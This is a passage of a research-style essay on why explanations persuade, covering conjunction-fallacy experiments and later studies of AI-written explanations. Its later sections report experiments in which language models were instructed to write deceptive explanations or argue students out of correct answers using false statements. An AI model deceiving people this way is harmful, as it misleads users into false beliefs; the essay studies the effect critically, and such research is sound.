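The two witnesses' agreement was so informative because they were independent, and an explanation that one author writes to support one answer lacks that independence. If a language model gives five steps that all lead to its answer, the steps fit together partly because the model generated each one to follow from the earlier ones. This is more like one witness repeating Smith's name than several witnesses naming him independently. The coherence is still some evidence, but not much if the author can argue almost as fluently for wrong answers. A lawyer's story also has a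 single author, but at a trial the other side can call witnesses whose testimony the lawyer doesn't control.

If two steps in an explanation contradict each other, at least one is wrong, even when the same author wrote both. Consistency is less informative, because two steps that agree can both be false. A second explanation from the same model is a weaker check than it seems, because whatever caused a mistake in the first may cause it again in the second.

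## Probability experiments on detail and chains of steps

The reason a longer story is less likely to be true throughout is the conjunction rule of probability theory, which takes one line to prove. For any claims A and B,

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B, if A is true) ≤ P(A)

because the second factor can't be greater than 1. "The butler did it because he was in debt" is therefore never more probable than "the butler did it", even if the debt makes the accusation easier to believe. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, found that people often judge the longer claim to be more probable, and they named this error the conjunction fallacy.

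### The Linda problem

Tversky and Kahneman's best-known problem describes Linda, a bright and outspoken 31-year-old who studied philosophy and cared deeply about discrimination as a student. They wrote the description to fit a feminist but not a bank teller. They asked people how probable it was that Linda was a bank teller, and how probable it was that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. The table shows how many people favoured the longer claim in different versions of the problem.

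| Task | Participants | Favoured the longer claim |
|---|---|---|
| Rank eight statements, including these two | 88 undergraduates | 89% |
| Rank eight statements, including these two | 32 doctoral students in decision science | 85% |
| Choose the more probable of the two | 142 undergraduates | 85% |
| Rate both from 1 to 9 | 119 undergraduates | 82% |
| Rate both, with the shorter claim adding "whether or not she is active in the feminist movement" | 75 undergraduates | 57% |
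| Choose one to bet on for an imaginary $10 | 60 undergraduates | 56% |
| Rate both from 1 to 9 | 64 graduate students who had taken several statistics courses | 36% |

Training in statistics helped a good deal when people rated only the two claims, but it made little difference when they had to notice those claims in a list of eight.

Tversky and Kahneman also asked 58 students which of two arguments was more convincing. The valid one was that every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, while some female bank tellers are not feminists. The invalid one was that Linda resembles a feminist more than she resembles a bank teller. Most (65%) preferred the invalid argument. In a problem about rolls of a die, by contrast, 76% of 88 students picked the valid argument. People can recognise a valid argument of this kind, but a strong impression of Linda seems to make this harder.

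Tversky and Kahneman attribute the fallacy to representativeness, which is how closely something matches a stereotype or other mental model. People's average rankings of the statements by probability correlated 0.98 with other people's rankings by resemblance to Linda. When the researchers described her only as a 31-year-old woman, almost everyone obeyed the rule. Resemblance may not fully explain the fallacy, though. In *The illusion of replacement in research into the development of thinking biases*, Morsanyi, Chiesi and colleagues found far fewer errors when neither part of the longer claim fitted the description, but the error rate was still fairly high.

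Medical knowledge did not stop doctors from judging a combination of symptoms more probable than one of its parts. Tversky and Kahneman gave 103 internists problems such as one about a woman with a blood clot in her lungs. Partial paralysis is very unusual in such patients, while shortness of breath is typical. On average, 91% of the doctors ranked an unusual symptom as less probable than the same symptom combined with a typical one. Of the 62 doctors who answered a question about how they had read the single symptom, 60 said they had assumed the patient could have others, so they had not taken it to be the only one.

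### Motives, causes and forecasts

Explanations often add a cause or motive to a claim, as did several of Tversky and Kahneman's other problems. In one, 171 students read about Mr P., a businessman who had been convicted of smuggling and was under police investigation again. They ranked possible findings by probability. For half of them, one finding was that he had killed an employee. For the others, it was that he had killed the employee to stop him from talking to the police. Adding the motive excludes killings for any other reason, so it can only make the claim less probable. But 50% of the students given the motive ranked the killing above the possibility that Mr P. was a drug addict, compared with 23% of those not given it. Tversky and Kahneman found that motives tend to have this effect when they explain the act well, seem fairly likely in themselves and aren't obvious.

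Of 115 students, 58% thought a randomly chosen man was more likely to have had a heart attack and be over 55 than to have had a heart attack. The error rate fell to 29% when the man over 55 was a second, unrelated man. The heart attack and the age were each as probable as before, so much of the error must have come from the link between them.

Experts in forecasting made similar errors. In July 1982, Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another estimated the probability of both a Russian invasion of Poland and this suspension. The average estimates (geometric means) were 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for both events. The average estimate for a 30% fall in American oil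 consumption was 0.22% by itself and 0.36% when combined with a dramatic rise in oil prices.

If the groups were similar, the two averages in each pair can't both be right, but the experiment doesn't show which was wrong. Forecasters who read only about the suspension may have put its probability too low because they didn't think of anything that could cause it, in which case the scenario gave the other group useful information. Anyone who learned of a likely route to a suspension should have raised their estimate of a suspension by *any* route at least as much as their estimate of a suspension by that route, but nobody in this experiment had to compare the two.

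### Disputes over the fallacy

People may have taken "Linda is a bank teller" to mean that she is a bank teller and not a feminist, in which case preferring the longer claim could be correct. *Debating the conjunction fallacy* quotes one reply, a guess that most bank tellers are probably not active feminists, even if they demonstrated as students. Better evidence comes from a version in which each person saw only one of the claims, so nothing suggested the narrower meaning. Undergraduates ranked "feminist bank teller" 3.3 on average and "bank teller" 4.4, with 1 as the most probable. The forum post *Conjunction Fallacy* likewise argues that none of the forecasters could have read "suspension" as "suspension without an invasion".

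The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer objects to the wider research programme, which he describes as a list of supposed biases and a set of heuristics (rules of thumb) to explain them (Gigerenzer 1991). He and Ralph Hertwig argued in 1999 that "probable" can also mean plausible or believable, and that people who use it this way are not making a mistake about probability. Questions about frequencies avoid the word, and Tversky and Kahneman had already found that such questions reduce errors. When they asked students what percentage of men had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one, 65% gave the second group the higher figure. When they asked for numbers out of 100 men instead, this fell to 25%, and to 11% among students who also estimated how many of the men were over 55.

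The meaning of "probable" can't explain all the errors, however. Another of Tversky and Kahneman's experiments asked a question that didn't use the word. Students chose a sequence of colours and won $25 if it came up in 20 rolls of a die with four green faces and two red ones. One option was red, green, red, red, red. Another added a green at the start, so it could come up only if the first did. Yet 65% of those playing for real money chose the longer sequence, which looks more like what a mostly green die would produce.

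In 2001 Hertwig and Daniel Kahneman ran a joint experiment to test their disagreement, with Barbara Mellers as arbiter, and got mixed results. Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues repeated the experiment online with 1,032 people (*Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*, 2021). Participants read about Linda and about James, a college dropout from a bohemian family who had travelled to Asia to learn crafts. Each participant estimated how many of 100 people like Linda or James would fit one description. The table gives the averages.

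| Description | Linda | James |
|---|---|---|
| Likely part alone (feminists; artists) | 58.4 | 36.2 |
| Unlikely part alone (bank tellers; Republicans) | 9.9 | 18.4 |
| Both parts, joined by "and" | 18.8 | 15.2 |
| Both parts, joined by "and are" | 19.6 | 15.6 |

Hertwig had suggested that people might read "bank tellers and feminists" as the two groups added together, as in "friends and relatives". The wording "bank tellers and are feminists" should prevent that reading, but it made no difference. The Linda problem produced the error even with frequencies and clearer wording, while the James problem produced none, so *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects*, a page in FORRT's atlas of replications, records the outcome as mixed. The fallacy is real but depends heavily on the example. Tversky and Kahneman said they had designed their problems to elicit errors, so the high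 rates they found don't show how common the error is in ordinary life.

Vincenzo Crupi, Branden Fitelson and Katya Tentori proposed in 2008 that people confuse the probability of a claim with how much the evidence confirms it. For example, someone might give a 2% chance that Linda is a bank teller and a 0.2% chance that she is a feminist bank teller before reading her description, then 1% and 0.7% afterwards. "Bank teller" is more probable both times, but the description lowers its probability (a likelihood ratio of about 0.5) and raises that of "feminist bank teller" (a ratio of about 3.5). People who reported this change instead of the probability itself would rank the longer claim higher.

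Tentori and her colleagues supported this idea with experiments that separated confirmation from probability. In one, people read that a man had a degree in violin performance. They were more inclined to add that he gave music lessons, which the degree confirms, than that he owned an umbrella, which is highly probable anyway. *The conjunction fallacy* (2025) identifies a confound in these materials, because the confirmed additions were also more relevant to the conversation. *The role of ANS acuity and numeracy* treats confirmation as one of two mechanisms behind the fallacy, the other being that people average the probabilities of the parts.

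If the confirmation account is right, people who are asked how probable a claim is instead judge how strongly the evidence supports it. That is a sensible question to answer, but the same confusion could mislead someone reading an explanation. A diagnosis of a very rare disease may be improbable even when an argument strongly supports it, and a reader who goes by the strength of the support will accept it too readily.

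A longer claim is also more informative. Tversky and Kahneman note that a forecast of 6% to 9% inflation can be more useful than one of 3% to 12%, although less likely to be right. People might rank the claims about Linda by how much they would learn from them. Tversky and Kahneman accept that this could make the error harder to avoid, but it doesn't explain errors in numerical estimates or bets. *Why the Conjunction Effect Is Rarely a Fallacy* points out that participants know little about Linda and that the experimenters might know more. Participants could then treat the mention of feminism as a hint. But even if the hint made them certain she was a feminist, the two claims would only become equally probable.

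### Explaining, imagining and unpacking

People also become more confident of a claim when they explain or imagine it themselves. In a 1980 study, Craig Anderson, Mark Lepper and Lee Ross gave people two case studies of firefighters, which suggested either that risk-takers make better firefighters or that they make worse ones. The researchers then revealed that they had invented the cases. Many participants went on believing in the relationship they had read about, especially if they had written an explanation of it, even though their explanations were no better as evidence than the invented cases.

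Just imagining an event can make it seem more likely. Before the 1976 presidential election, John Carroll had people imagine either Gerald Ford or Jimmy Carter winning, and they then thought that candidate more likely to win. Derek Koehler reviewed such studies in 1991 and concluded that any task that requires people to treat a claim as true for a while will increase their confidence in it. They look at the problem as if the claim were true and interpret the evidence accordingly. Explaining the opposite outcome can reduce the effect. In most of these studies, people produced the explanation or image themselves, so the results are only indirect evidence about readers. But readers also have to suppose for a moment that a conclusion is true to follow someone else's argument for it.

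Amos Tversky and Koehler's support theory, published in 1994, describes how thinking of more possibilities changes a judgment. It applies to descriptions of events, not to the events themselves, so two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. The judged probability of one hypothesis against its alternative is

support for the hypothesis / (support for the hypothesis + support for the alternative)

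Suppose the considerations that come to mind give "this answer is right" a support of 3 and "this answer is wrong" a support of 2. The judged probability that the answer is right is then 3 out of 5, or 60%. If an explanation raises the first figure to 5, the probability rises to 71%. If the reader then thinks of several ways the answer could be wrong, and the second figure also rises to 5, the probability falls to 50%.

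"Unpacking" means replacing a general description with a list of the possibilities it includes. The theory implies that this tends to increase support, because it reminds people of possibilities they had overlooked or makes the possibilities more salient. Tversky and Koehler's participants judged that 58% of deaths in the United States had natural causes. When others judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, their estimates added up to 73%, which was closer to the true figure of over 90%. Specifying a cause raised estimates in a similar way in Tversky and Kahneman's study. Students gave a 2.2% chance of a flood somewhere in North America that would drown more than 1,000 people, but a 3.1% chance of such a flood caused by a Californian earthquake, apparently because "flood" alone didn't bring an earthquake to mind.

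Unpacking can also make an event seem less probable. Steven Sloman and colleagues found in 2004 that people judged death from "pneumonia, diabetes, cirrhosis or any other disease" to be less probable than death from "disease". The examples were untypical and drew attention away from the most common fatal illnesses. Lists of typical examples made no difference in their experiments, which is a problem for the original theory. More detail can weaken a claim if it directs attention to unconvincing cases, much as adding weak arguments made the involved students in Petty and Cacioppo's experiment less persuaded.

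### Trivial detail in testimony

Details can persuade even when they do not explain the claim they accompany. In experiments published in 1989, Brad Bell and Elizabeth Loftus gave mock jurors an account of a trial for robbery and murder. In some versions, an eyewitness named the particular products someone had bought in the shop, while in others the witness said only that the person had bought a few items. The mock jurors were more inclined to convict when a prosecution witness gave the trivial details, apparently because they took such details as a sign of good memory. Like the order of the evidence in Pennington and Hastie's experiment, the details had no direct bearing on guilt.

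The details could still have been indirect evidence. The conjunction rule compares the probabilities of two claims, but a juror has to judge a claim given what a witness has said. "He did it and bought a soft drink" is less probable than "he did it", yet a witness who remembers the soft drink may have paid closer attention than one who doesn't. The jurors' inference is reasonable if detailed witnesses are more often right. A meta-analysis of cues to lying by Bella DePaulo and colleagues (2003) found that lies tend to contain somewhat fewer details than truthful accounts. But Gary Wells and Michael Leippe found in 1981 that witnesses who correctly identified a thief remembered less about the surroundings than those who picked the wrong person, perhaps because they had been looking at the thief's face.

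Detail also makes a speaker's claims easier to check. A till receipt could show that a witness named the wrong product, but it couldn't if the witness had only said "a few items". Liars who might be caught therefore have a reason to stay vague, which makes checkable detail a better sign of honesty. This holds only if somebody could check the details and the speaker would lose something by being wrong. A witness under cross-examination meets both conditions better than a language model or the author of an anonymous web page does.

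### Chains of steps

The conjunction rule sets only an upper limit on the probability that every step in a chain is correct. *Tversky and Kahneman’s Cognitive Illusions* gives the general formula for the probability itself, which multiplies the probabilities of the events, each conditional on the earlier ones having happened. If the steps are independent, ten steps that are each 95% certain are all correct with a probability of 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. The probability falls to 36% for twenty such steps, and to 35% for ten steps at 90%. An argument can therefore be more likely than not to contain an error even though each of its steps is very probably right.

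People tend not to multiply probabilities when judging a chain of steps. *Evaluation of compound probabilities in sequential choice* (Cohen, Chesnick and Haran, 1982; first published in 1971) simulated situations in which success depends on making the right choice at every stage, like choosing transport for each part of a journey. Earlier experiments had suggested to the researchers that many people add the chances at the different stages. For two stages with a 30% chance each, adding gives 60%, but the real chance is 9%.

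Maya Bar-Hillel's *On the subjective probability of compound events* (1973) reported a similar bias in choices between bets. One bet was on drawing a red marble from a bag that was half red. Another was on drawing red seven times in a row, replacing the marble each time, from a bag that was 90% red. Most people preferred the second bet, although it wins 48% of the time and the first wins 50%. People also preferred the first bet to one on drawing red at least once in seven draws from a bag that was 10% red, which wins 52% of the time. In both cases, they judged the chance of winning the series to be too close to the chance of drawing red once.

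People overestimate the chance that two events will both happen, even after practice with the individual events. Nilsson, Rieskamp and Jenny (2013), in *Exploring the Overestimation of Conjunctive Probabilities*, had 29 students watch marbles being drawn from five boxes and then estimate the chances of particular draws, with a bonus that depended on accuracy. On average, their estimates were only 0.03 too high for single draws but 0.18 too high for pairs. After a second round of practice, they were better at judging which pairs were more likely, but their estimates for pairs were still 0.17 too high on average. In a second experiment, giving people the probabilities of the single draws as a memory aid reduced the error, so it may come partly from the effort of keeping several numbers in mind.

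Other researchers found the same bias with different tasks. Beyth-Marom concluded in *The Subjective Probability of Conjunctions* (1981) that people use different strategies in different situations, and that all of these strategies lead to overestimates. In Fischhoff's *Judging Unlikely Conjunctions* (1985), fewer than half of the participants consistently judged a combination to be no more probable than its least likely part. Even they tended to overestimate the smallest probabilities.

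Nilsson and colleagues think many people take a weighted average:

estimate = 0.8 × the lower probability + 0.2 × the higher probability

For independent events with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.8, the averaging formula gives 0.56 as the probability of both, but the correct answer is 0.40. An average of two different probabilities is always higher than the lower one, so anyone who follows this formula will commit the conjunction fallacy whenever the probabilities differ. Averaging describes some judgments well, but not all. Applied to Chandrashekar and colleagues' averages, the formula predicts that 19.6 in 100 people like Linda would be feminist bank tellers, close to the estimates of 18.8 and 19.6. For James, it predicts 21.9, but people estimated about 15.

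These experiments mostly used two events or a series of identical ones, so applying them to a ten-step argument is an extrapolation. If readers did average, they would give ten steps at 95% a joint probability of 95%, and it would make no difference to them whether there were ten steps or fifty. (Reasoning traces shown to users can contain far more steps than that.)

### When multiplying misleads

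The 60% figure assumes that the steps are independent, but the steps of an argument often aren't. If all ten steps rest on the same reading of a question, they may all be right or all be wrong together, and the chance that every step is right could be as high as 95%. If no two steps are ever wrong together, the chance is only 50%. Without information about how the steps are related, we can say only that the probability is between 50% and 95%.

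The product is also only the probability that every step is right. The answer can be right even if a step is wrong, because two mistakes can cancel out or another argument may support the same answer. If two independent arguments each have a 60% chance of being sound, there is an 84% chance that at least one of them is. Bar-Hillel's results suggest that people underestimate this kind of combined probability, so a reader could be too confident in one long argument and not confident enough in a conclusion supported by several short ones.

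If the writer checks each step and fixes 80% of the errors, the chance of a remaining error falls from 5% to 1% per step, and the chance that all ten steps are right rises from 60% to 90%. A long calculation by a careful mathematician can therefore be very reliable, and readers who distrusted every long argument would reject many good ones.

By the conjunction rule, a chain of steps is never more probable than its least probable step, whether or not the steps are independent. If nine steps are each 99% likely to be right and the tenth is 50% likely, the chance that all ten are right is at most 50%. The average of the ten is 94%, so a reader who judges the argument by how convincing its steps are on the whole may hardly notice the step most likely to make it fail.

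## Experiments that vary the explanation given with an AI answer

People who accept a wrong answer from an AI system may be persuaded by its explanation, or they may believe the answer just because the system gave it. To find out which, researchers have compared answers given alone with the same answers given with bad or plausible explanations.

Malin Eiband and colleagues applied the idea of the copying-machine experiment to AI in *The impact of placebic explanations on trust in intelligent systems* (2019). They studied trust in the system. People can report trusting a system without accepting a particular answer from it, so later experiments have measured whether people change their minds.

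### Bad and plausible explanations of health claims

*Right, No Matter Why* (Sergeeva, Sergeeva and colleagues, 2023) compared bad explanations with plausible ones. In the experiment, 300 Americans rated ten health claims, such as "Coughing can effectively stop a heart attack", from −10 (certainly false) to 10 (certainly true). A simulated fact-checking assistant then said whether each claim was likely to be true, and participants could change their rating. The assistant was wrong about five of the ten.

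About a third of the participants saw only the verdict. Another third also saw a bad explanation, which was irrelevant, was vague or argued for a different conclusion. The rest saw a plausible explanation written by ChatGPT, which the researchers had asked to argue both for and against each claim. The table gives averages across the claims, calculated from the published results. "Changed sides" means that a participant went from thinking a claim true, or having no opinion, to thinking it false, or the reverse.

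| | Moved towards wrong advice | Moved towards correct advice | Changed sides | Average shift towards the advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 55% | 60% | 24% | 2.7 points |
| Bad explanation | 59% | 61% | 25% | 2.8 points |
| Plausible explanation | 72% | 66% | 35% | 4.6 points |

Bad explanations made almost no difference on average. Across all ten claims, 58% of people moved towards a verdict with no explanation, 60% towards one with a bad explanation and 69% towards one with a plausible explanation. Sergeeva and colleagues conclude that the quality of the explanation matters much less than getting advice at all. That fairly summarises how many people moved but not how far, because a plausible explanation increased the average shift by about 70%. The study also had no comparison group that rated the claims twice without advice, so some of the people who moved towards a verdict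 with no explanation might have changed their rating anyway.

Plausible explanations raised the share of people who moved towards the assistant's advice by 17 percentage points when the advice was wrong and by 6 when it was correct. However, the wrong and correct advice concerned different claims, and people who already agreed with correct advice had less room to move towards it. The practical effect was still large. Before the advice, the average opinion was right on three of the five claims that the assistant got wrong. It remained right on all three when the assistant gave a verdict without an explanation, but on none of them when it added a plausible explanation.

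The average for bad explanations combines varied results. For the false claim that a shower sobers you up, the bad explanation was about drinking soda, and only 41% of people moved towards the advice, compared with 53% of those who saw the verdict alone. For the claim about coughing, the bad explanation was that "recent research" supported the technique, which was brief and false but about the right subject, and 79% moved, compared with 66%. The explanation closest to an empty one accompanied the claim that women who live together have synchronised menstrual cycles. It was only that finding the exact cause would take more research, and 58% moved, compared with 54%. With about 100 people in each group, most of these differences could be due to chance, but they suggest that people noticed what the explanations were about.

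The bad explanations did not work better than no explanation, as they should have if people responded to the mere form of a reason. This is evidence against habitual compliance and for the view that people respond to content. The experiment does not show which part of the content they responded to, because the plausible explanations were more relevant than the bad ones and often longer and more technical. Participants who were influenced by the verdict alone may have been making a reasonable inference, since the researchers had told them that they were testing an assistant that checks health misinformation, and nobody told them during the experiment that it was wrong half the time.

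The correlation between participants' reported trust in the assistant and how much they changed their ratings was mostly weak, and it tended to be weakest among those who saw plausible explanations. Sergeeva and colleagues suggest that people rely on a system's reputation when its explanation is poor or missing, but judge a plausible explanation on its merits. If so, a finding that empty explanations raise trust would be weak evidence about whether people accept wrong answers.

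Of those who saw bad explanations, 42% complained about the quality of the advice, but on most claims a majority of the group still moved towards it. This doesn't prove that people followed advice they knew to be bad, since those who complained may have been the ones who didn't move. The participants also had little incentive to be accurate, which may have made them more willing to follow the assistant's advice.

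### False explanations of news headlines

In *Deceptive AI Systems That Give Explanations Are More Convincing Than Honest AI* (2024), Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues tested explanations written to defend a wrong verdict. They had 1,192 people each rate 20 news headlines or trivia statements from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). An AI system then labelled each statement true or false, and about half the labels were wrong. Some participants saw only the label, and others also saw an explanation written by GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI. Participants could then revise their ratings.

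A wrong label by itself raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72 points. Adding an explanation raised belief in false headlines by another 0.32 points and lowered belief in true ones by another 0.72, making both effects more than 40% larger. As with the health claims, the label had a larger effect than the explanation.

Participants also changed their ratings more after deceptive explanations than after honest ones. Danry and colleagues suggest that false explanations, like false news, may be more novel or emotional. A simpler possibility is that many people had already judged the headlines roughly correctly, so honest explanations gave them less reason to change their ratings. The researchers had not preregistered this comparison.

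The researchers then looked at whether the explanations were logically valid, meaning that the verdict would have to be true if the explanation were. One explanation for a headline about the news channel Newsmax planning to expand was that the channel supported Donald Trump and had hired his former campaign manager. Both statements could be true without the channel planning to expand, so the explanation was invalid. People believed false headlines less when the deceptive explanation was invalid than when it was valid (p = 0.02).

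Danry and colleagues think this suggests that training in logic could protect people. The results for true headlines fit that interpretation less well. If readers saw through invalid arguments that a true headline was false, they should have kept believing the headline. Instead, the estimated effect of invalidity on belief was again negative (−0.31), though not significant (p = 0.13). Each headline also had only one deceptive explanation, so the valid and invalid explanations accompanied different headlines, and some of the apparent effect of logic could have come from the headlines themselves.

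Another doubt concerns the trivia materials. One example printed in the paper treats "The black box in a plane is black" as true, although flight recorders are orange. Its "honest" explanation mentions a corrosion-proof paint known as matte black, and its "deceptive" one says that the box is bright orange. Unless the mistake is only in the printed example, the researchers' fact-checking missed a false explanation with a convincing technical detail. The results for headlines come from separate materials.

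People who did well on problems with a tempting wrong answer were no less affected by wrong labels, with or without explanations. People who said they knew more about a headline's topic believed false headlines slightly more after a deceptive explanation. They may have overestimated their understanding, but the researchers did not test what participants knew.

The experiment favours content over form, mainly because the explanations' validity made some difference. It can't properly separate the two, because nobody saw an empty explanation. It also can't rule out reasonable inference, because the deceptive explanations contained what looked like new facts, and a reader who couldn't check them could sensibly have treated them as evidence.

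### Arguments for and against the same answer

Arguments can change people's judgments even on everyday subjects and without adding new facts. In *Arguments that Alter Minds*, Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025) took 100 questions from two tests of common sense, each with its correct answer and one wrong answer. One question was where a person without a car might listen to talk radio in private, and the correct answer was the bedroom. GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, wrote an argument for each answer and another against it. Its argument for the bedroom was that bedrooms are private, and the one against was that many people share a bedroom.

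The researchers collected 3,000 ratings of how plausible the answers were, from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely). Some raters saw one of the arguments, and others saw both, as in experiments on how to help people reject wrong answers. The table averages the results for the two tests. The ratings without an argument come from an earlier study.

| | Correct answer | Wrong answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
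| No argument | 4.23 | 2.38 | 1.85 |
| Argument for the answer | 3.88 | 2.84 | 1.04 |
| Argument against the answer | 3.00 | 1.91 | 1.09 |

An argument in favour of an answer made wrong answers seem more plausible but correct answers seem less plausible. Palta and colleagues explain this with the philosopher Paul Grice's principle that speakers should say no more than they need to. If someone argues at length that a dropped glass is likely to break, listeners may wonder whether it is in doubt. This would be a problem for the idea that any explanation raises acceptance, because a reasonable argument for a correct answer apparently lowered it.

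The comparison with the earlier study is less reliable because different people gave the ratings at a different time. If the newer raters were more reluctant to use the ends of the scale, correct answers would score lower and wrong answers higher regardless of the argument. Comparing the two new conditions avoids this problem. Arguing for an answer rather than against it raised ratings by nearly the same amount whether the answer was correct (0.88 points) or wrong (0.93 points). The gap between ratings of correct and wrong answers, used here to measure how well people told them apart, was about one point in both conditions.

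The form of a reason alone can't explain this result, because the arguments for and against had the same form. The result fits the studies in which people became more confident of something after imagining or explaining it. The argument that bedrooms are often shared contained no information about the person in the question, but it brought to mind a situation in which the answer would be wrong. Lack of knowledge is a less likely explanation here than for health claims, since the raters presumably knew what bedrooms are like.

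Palta and colleagues found almost no relationship between the number of words in an argument and how far the rating changed. This is evidence against length as a superficial cue, but only for differences in length among arguments that one model wrote to the same instructions. The study also can't separate the effect of imagining a situation from the effect of finding a short account coherent, because a good argument of this kind leads readers to do both. Raters also judged plausibility rather than correctness, and it may be quite reasonable to call an unlikely answer "plausible" after someone has described how it could be right.

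### Stronger wording

If the wording of an explanation persuades people, a more forceful version should persuade them more. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) tested this with 320 people, who predicted either whether a student would pass a class or whether a person earned more than a certain amount. For each case, participants saw a table of facts, such as the student's absences and weekly hours of study, and a prediction by GPT-4o. One group saw nothing else. The other three groups also saw an explanation the model had written, which was neutral for one group, persuasive for another and extremely persuasive for the third. Each person made 20 decisions and learned after each one whether it was correct.

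People followed the AI's prediction significantly more often with a neutral explanation than with none (p = 0.03). The persuasive style had a similar but weaker effect (p < 0.09). The extremely persuasive style did not raise reliance further and, if anything, reduced it. These explanations contained exaggerated and manipulative language, so participants may have noticed the attempt to persuade them. They also took much longer to decide after reading them.

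Accuracy was about the same in all four groups. Because GPT-4o was right about 70% of the time, following all its predictions 5 percentage points more often, for example, should have raised accuracy by 2 points (0.7 × 5 − 0.3 × 5). A finding by Marusich and colleagues may explain why accuracy didn't rise. People who saw only predictions followed the right ones more often than the wrong ones, but explanations increased reliance on wrong predictions at least as much as on right ones, and in some conditions more.

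This finding comes from an unplanned analysis. The flat accuracy supports it only weakly, because each participant made only 20 decisions, and an experiment with 80 people in each group would usually miss a 2-point improvement. Still, nothing in the results suggests that explanations helped people tell right predictions from wrong ones. Among participants who saw no explanation or a neutral one, 31% were more accurate than the AI, compared with 23% of those who saw a persuasive one, but this difference could easily be due to chance.

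The four groups differed in how much they read and how long they waited. The explanations appeared word by word, to imitate a chatbot, and people couldn't answer until the text was complete. Comparisons among the three kinds of explanation are more reliable because they were similar in length and reading level, and they suggest that rhetorical force adds little to an ordinary explanation. It is less clear what the ordinary explanation contributed. It may have drawn attention to facts in the table that supported the prediction and away from those that did not, or any text of that length might have had the same effect. Testing an empty explanation of the same length would have distinguished between these possibilities.

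Explanations may also make people overestimate how often a model is right. Marusich and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Mark Steyvers and colleagues, *What large language models know and what people think they know*, which compared people's confidence in a model's answers with the model's own confidence. People who saw an explanation tended to think the model was more accurate than it was. They may have taken a fluent explanation as a sign that the model knew the answer, but the finding doesn't rule out that they were responding to length or confident wording.

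### A bare hint or a conversation

The participants in these experiments mostly judged things they had little reason to be sure about. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) also tested whether an AI could argue people out of correct answers they were confident in. Students answered 30 two-choice questions about subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for up to five minutes each. The researchers had instructed the model to argue for a particular answer and allowed it to make false statements, so the results show what a model can do when instructed to persuade, not what an assistant normally does.

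In the third experiment, half of the 420 students had a conversation with the assistant, and the other half received only a hint, such as "The correct answer is: A". For each student, the assistant was either right on all of the first four questions or wrong on all of them, and some students were told the correct answer after each question. On the fifth question, the assistant argued against a correct answer that students had given with an average confidence of 95%. The table shows how many students gave up that answer.

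| | Assistant previously right | Assistant previously wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation, with feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation, no feedback | 38% | 48% |
| Hint, with feedback | 25% | 6% |
| Hint, no feedback | 19% | 16% |

Overall, 42% of students abandoned the correct answer after a conversation and 17% after a hint, so the conversation did more than the bare verdict to change these firmly held answers. For health claims and headlines, by contrast, the verdict alone had most of the effect. People may accept a bare verdict when they have no strong opinion but need some argument before they give up an answer they are sure of. The experiments differ in too many other ways to establish this, and a direct test would have to vary people's initial confidence.

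The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the explanation. In a conversation, the model could respond to objections, build rapport and refer back to earlier discussions, and the student spent more time on the question. The way the source was described may have mattered too. Students in the hint group read that they would get a hint from an "experimental AI assistant", while the standard instructions for conversations described an "advisor". A written explanation without interaction would be a useful third condition, since it is closer to what most raters see.

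### Track record and feedback

Students with feedback learned from the assistant's record. If it had been wrong four times, a conversation persuaded only 21% of them, compared with 67% if it had been right. Under Bayes' rule, they should have reacted even more strongly. On a question with two options, an adviser who is always wrong is as useful as one who is always right, because a listener can choose the other answer. Four errors don't prove that an adviser is always wrong, but they gave a student who was 95% sure of an answer good reason to keep it.

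Without feedback, the assistant's record made no significant difference. This matches an earlier experiment by Jones and colleagues, in which 128 students got no feedback and the final question was one they had been unsure about. The assistant persuaded 90% of them when it had been right on the four earlier questions and 89% when it had been wrong on all four. The students said afterwards that the assistant with the perfect record had been incorrect less often, but this did not affect what they did.

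People who are unsure may switch answers without being persuaded, so these percentages have to be compared with a baseline. Jones and colleagues put the chance of switching without persuasion at half the student's doubt, which is about 40% for the uncertain questions and under 3% for answers held with 95% confidence. The 17% who gave in to a bare hint on questions they were sure about may therefore reflect more persuasion than it first appears.

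The effect of feedback suggests that people were making a reasonable inference rather than complying out of fixed habit. They trusted the assistant at first and stopped when they had evidence against it. Among students who received feedback, even a hint persuaded 25% if the assistant had been right before, compared with 6% if it had not, so they could learn how reliable a source was without hearing any argument. Raters who never find out which answers were correct cannot learn this way.

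Students' own knowledge seemed to give them some protection against wrong answers. In the first two experiments, their first question was always one they felt sure about. When they disagreed with the assistant on it, the assistant persuaded 84% of them if it was right and 57% if it was wrong. On the final question, which they had been unsure about, the assistant was no more persuasive when it was right, and in the first experiment it persuaded 76% when it was right and 82% when it was wrong. Students who were confidently right may have known something that let them spot a bad argument, but they may also have been harder to persuade for other reasons, such as having learned the answer at school.

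This fits the criticism in *From Plausible to Actionable* that studies of plausibility ignore the reader's expertise. Sergeeva and colleagues found no sign that medical knowledge reduced the effect of AI advice, but few of their participants had any, and they measured it only by self-report.

### Language models and human persuaders

In their last experiment, Jones and colleagues compared the language model with other participants, who argued for an assigned answer by text message. The model persuaded people 83% of the time, while the human persuaders did so 65% of the time. A record of right answers also helped the model more than it helped the human persuaders. If people had simply learned how often an adviser's answers were correct, the same record should have helped both equally.

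The model's advantage could have come from its arguments, since it can quickly produce them on any topic, while a student told to defend a wrong answer in physics may have little to say. It could also have come from people's beliefs about computers, if they took four correct answers from a machine as evidence of general ability but attributed a fellow student's four correct answers to luck. The experiment can't separate these two causes because the model and the students wrote different messages. Showing people identical messages labeled as coming from a person or an AI would isolate the effect of the source.

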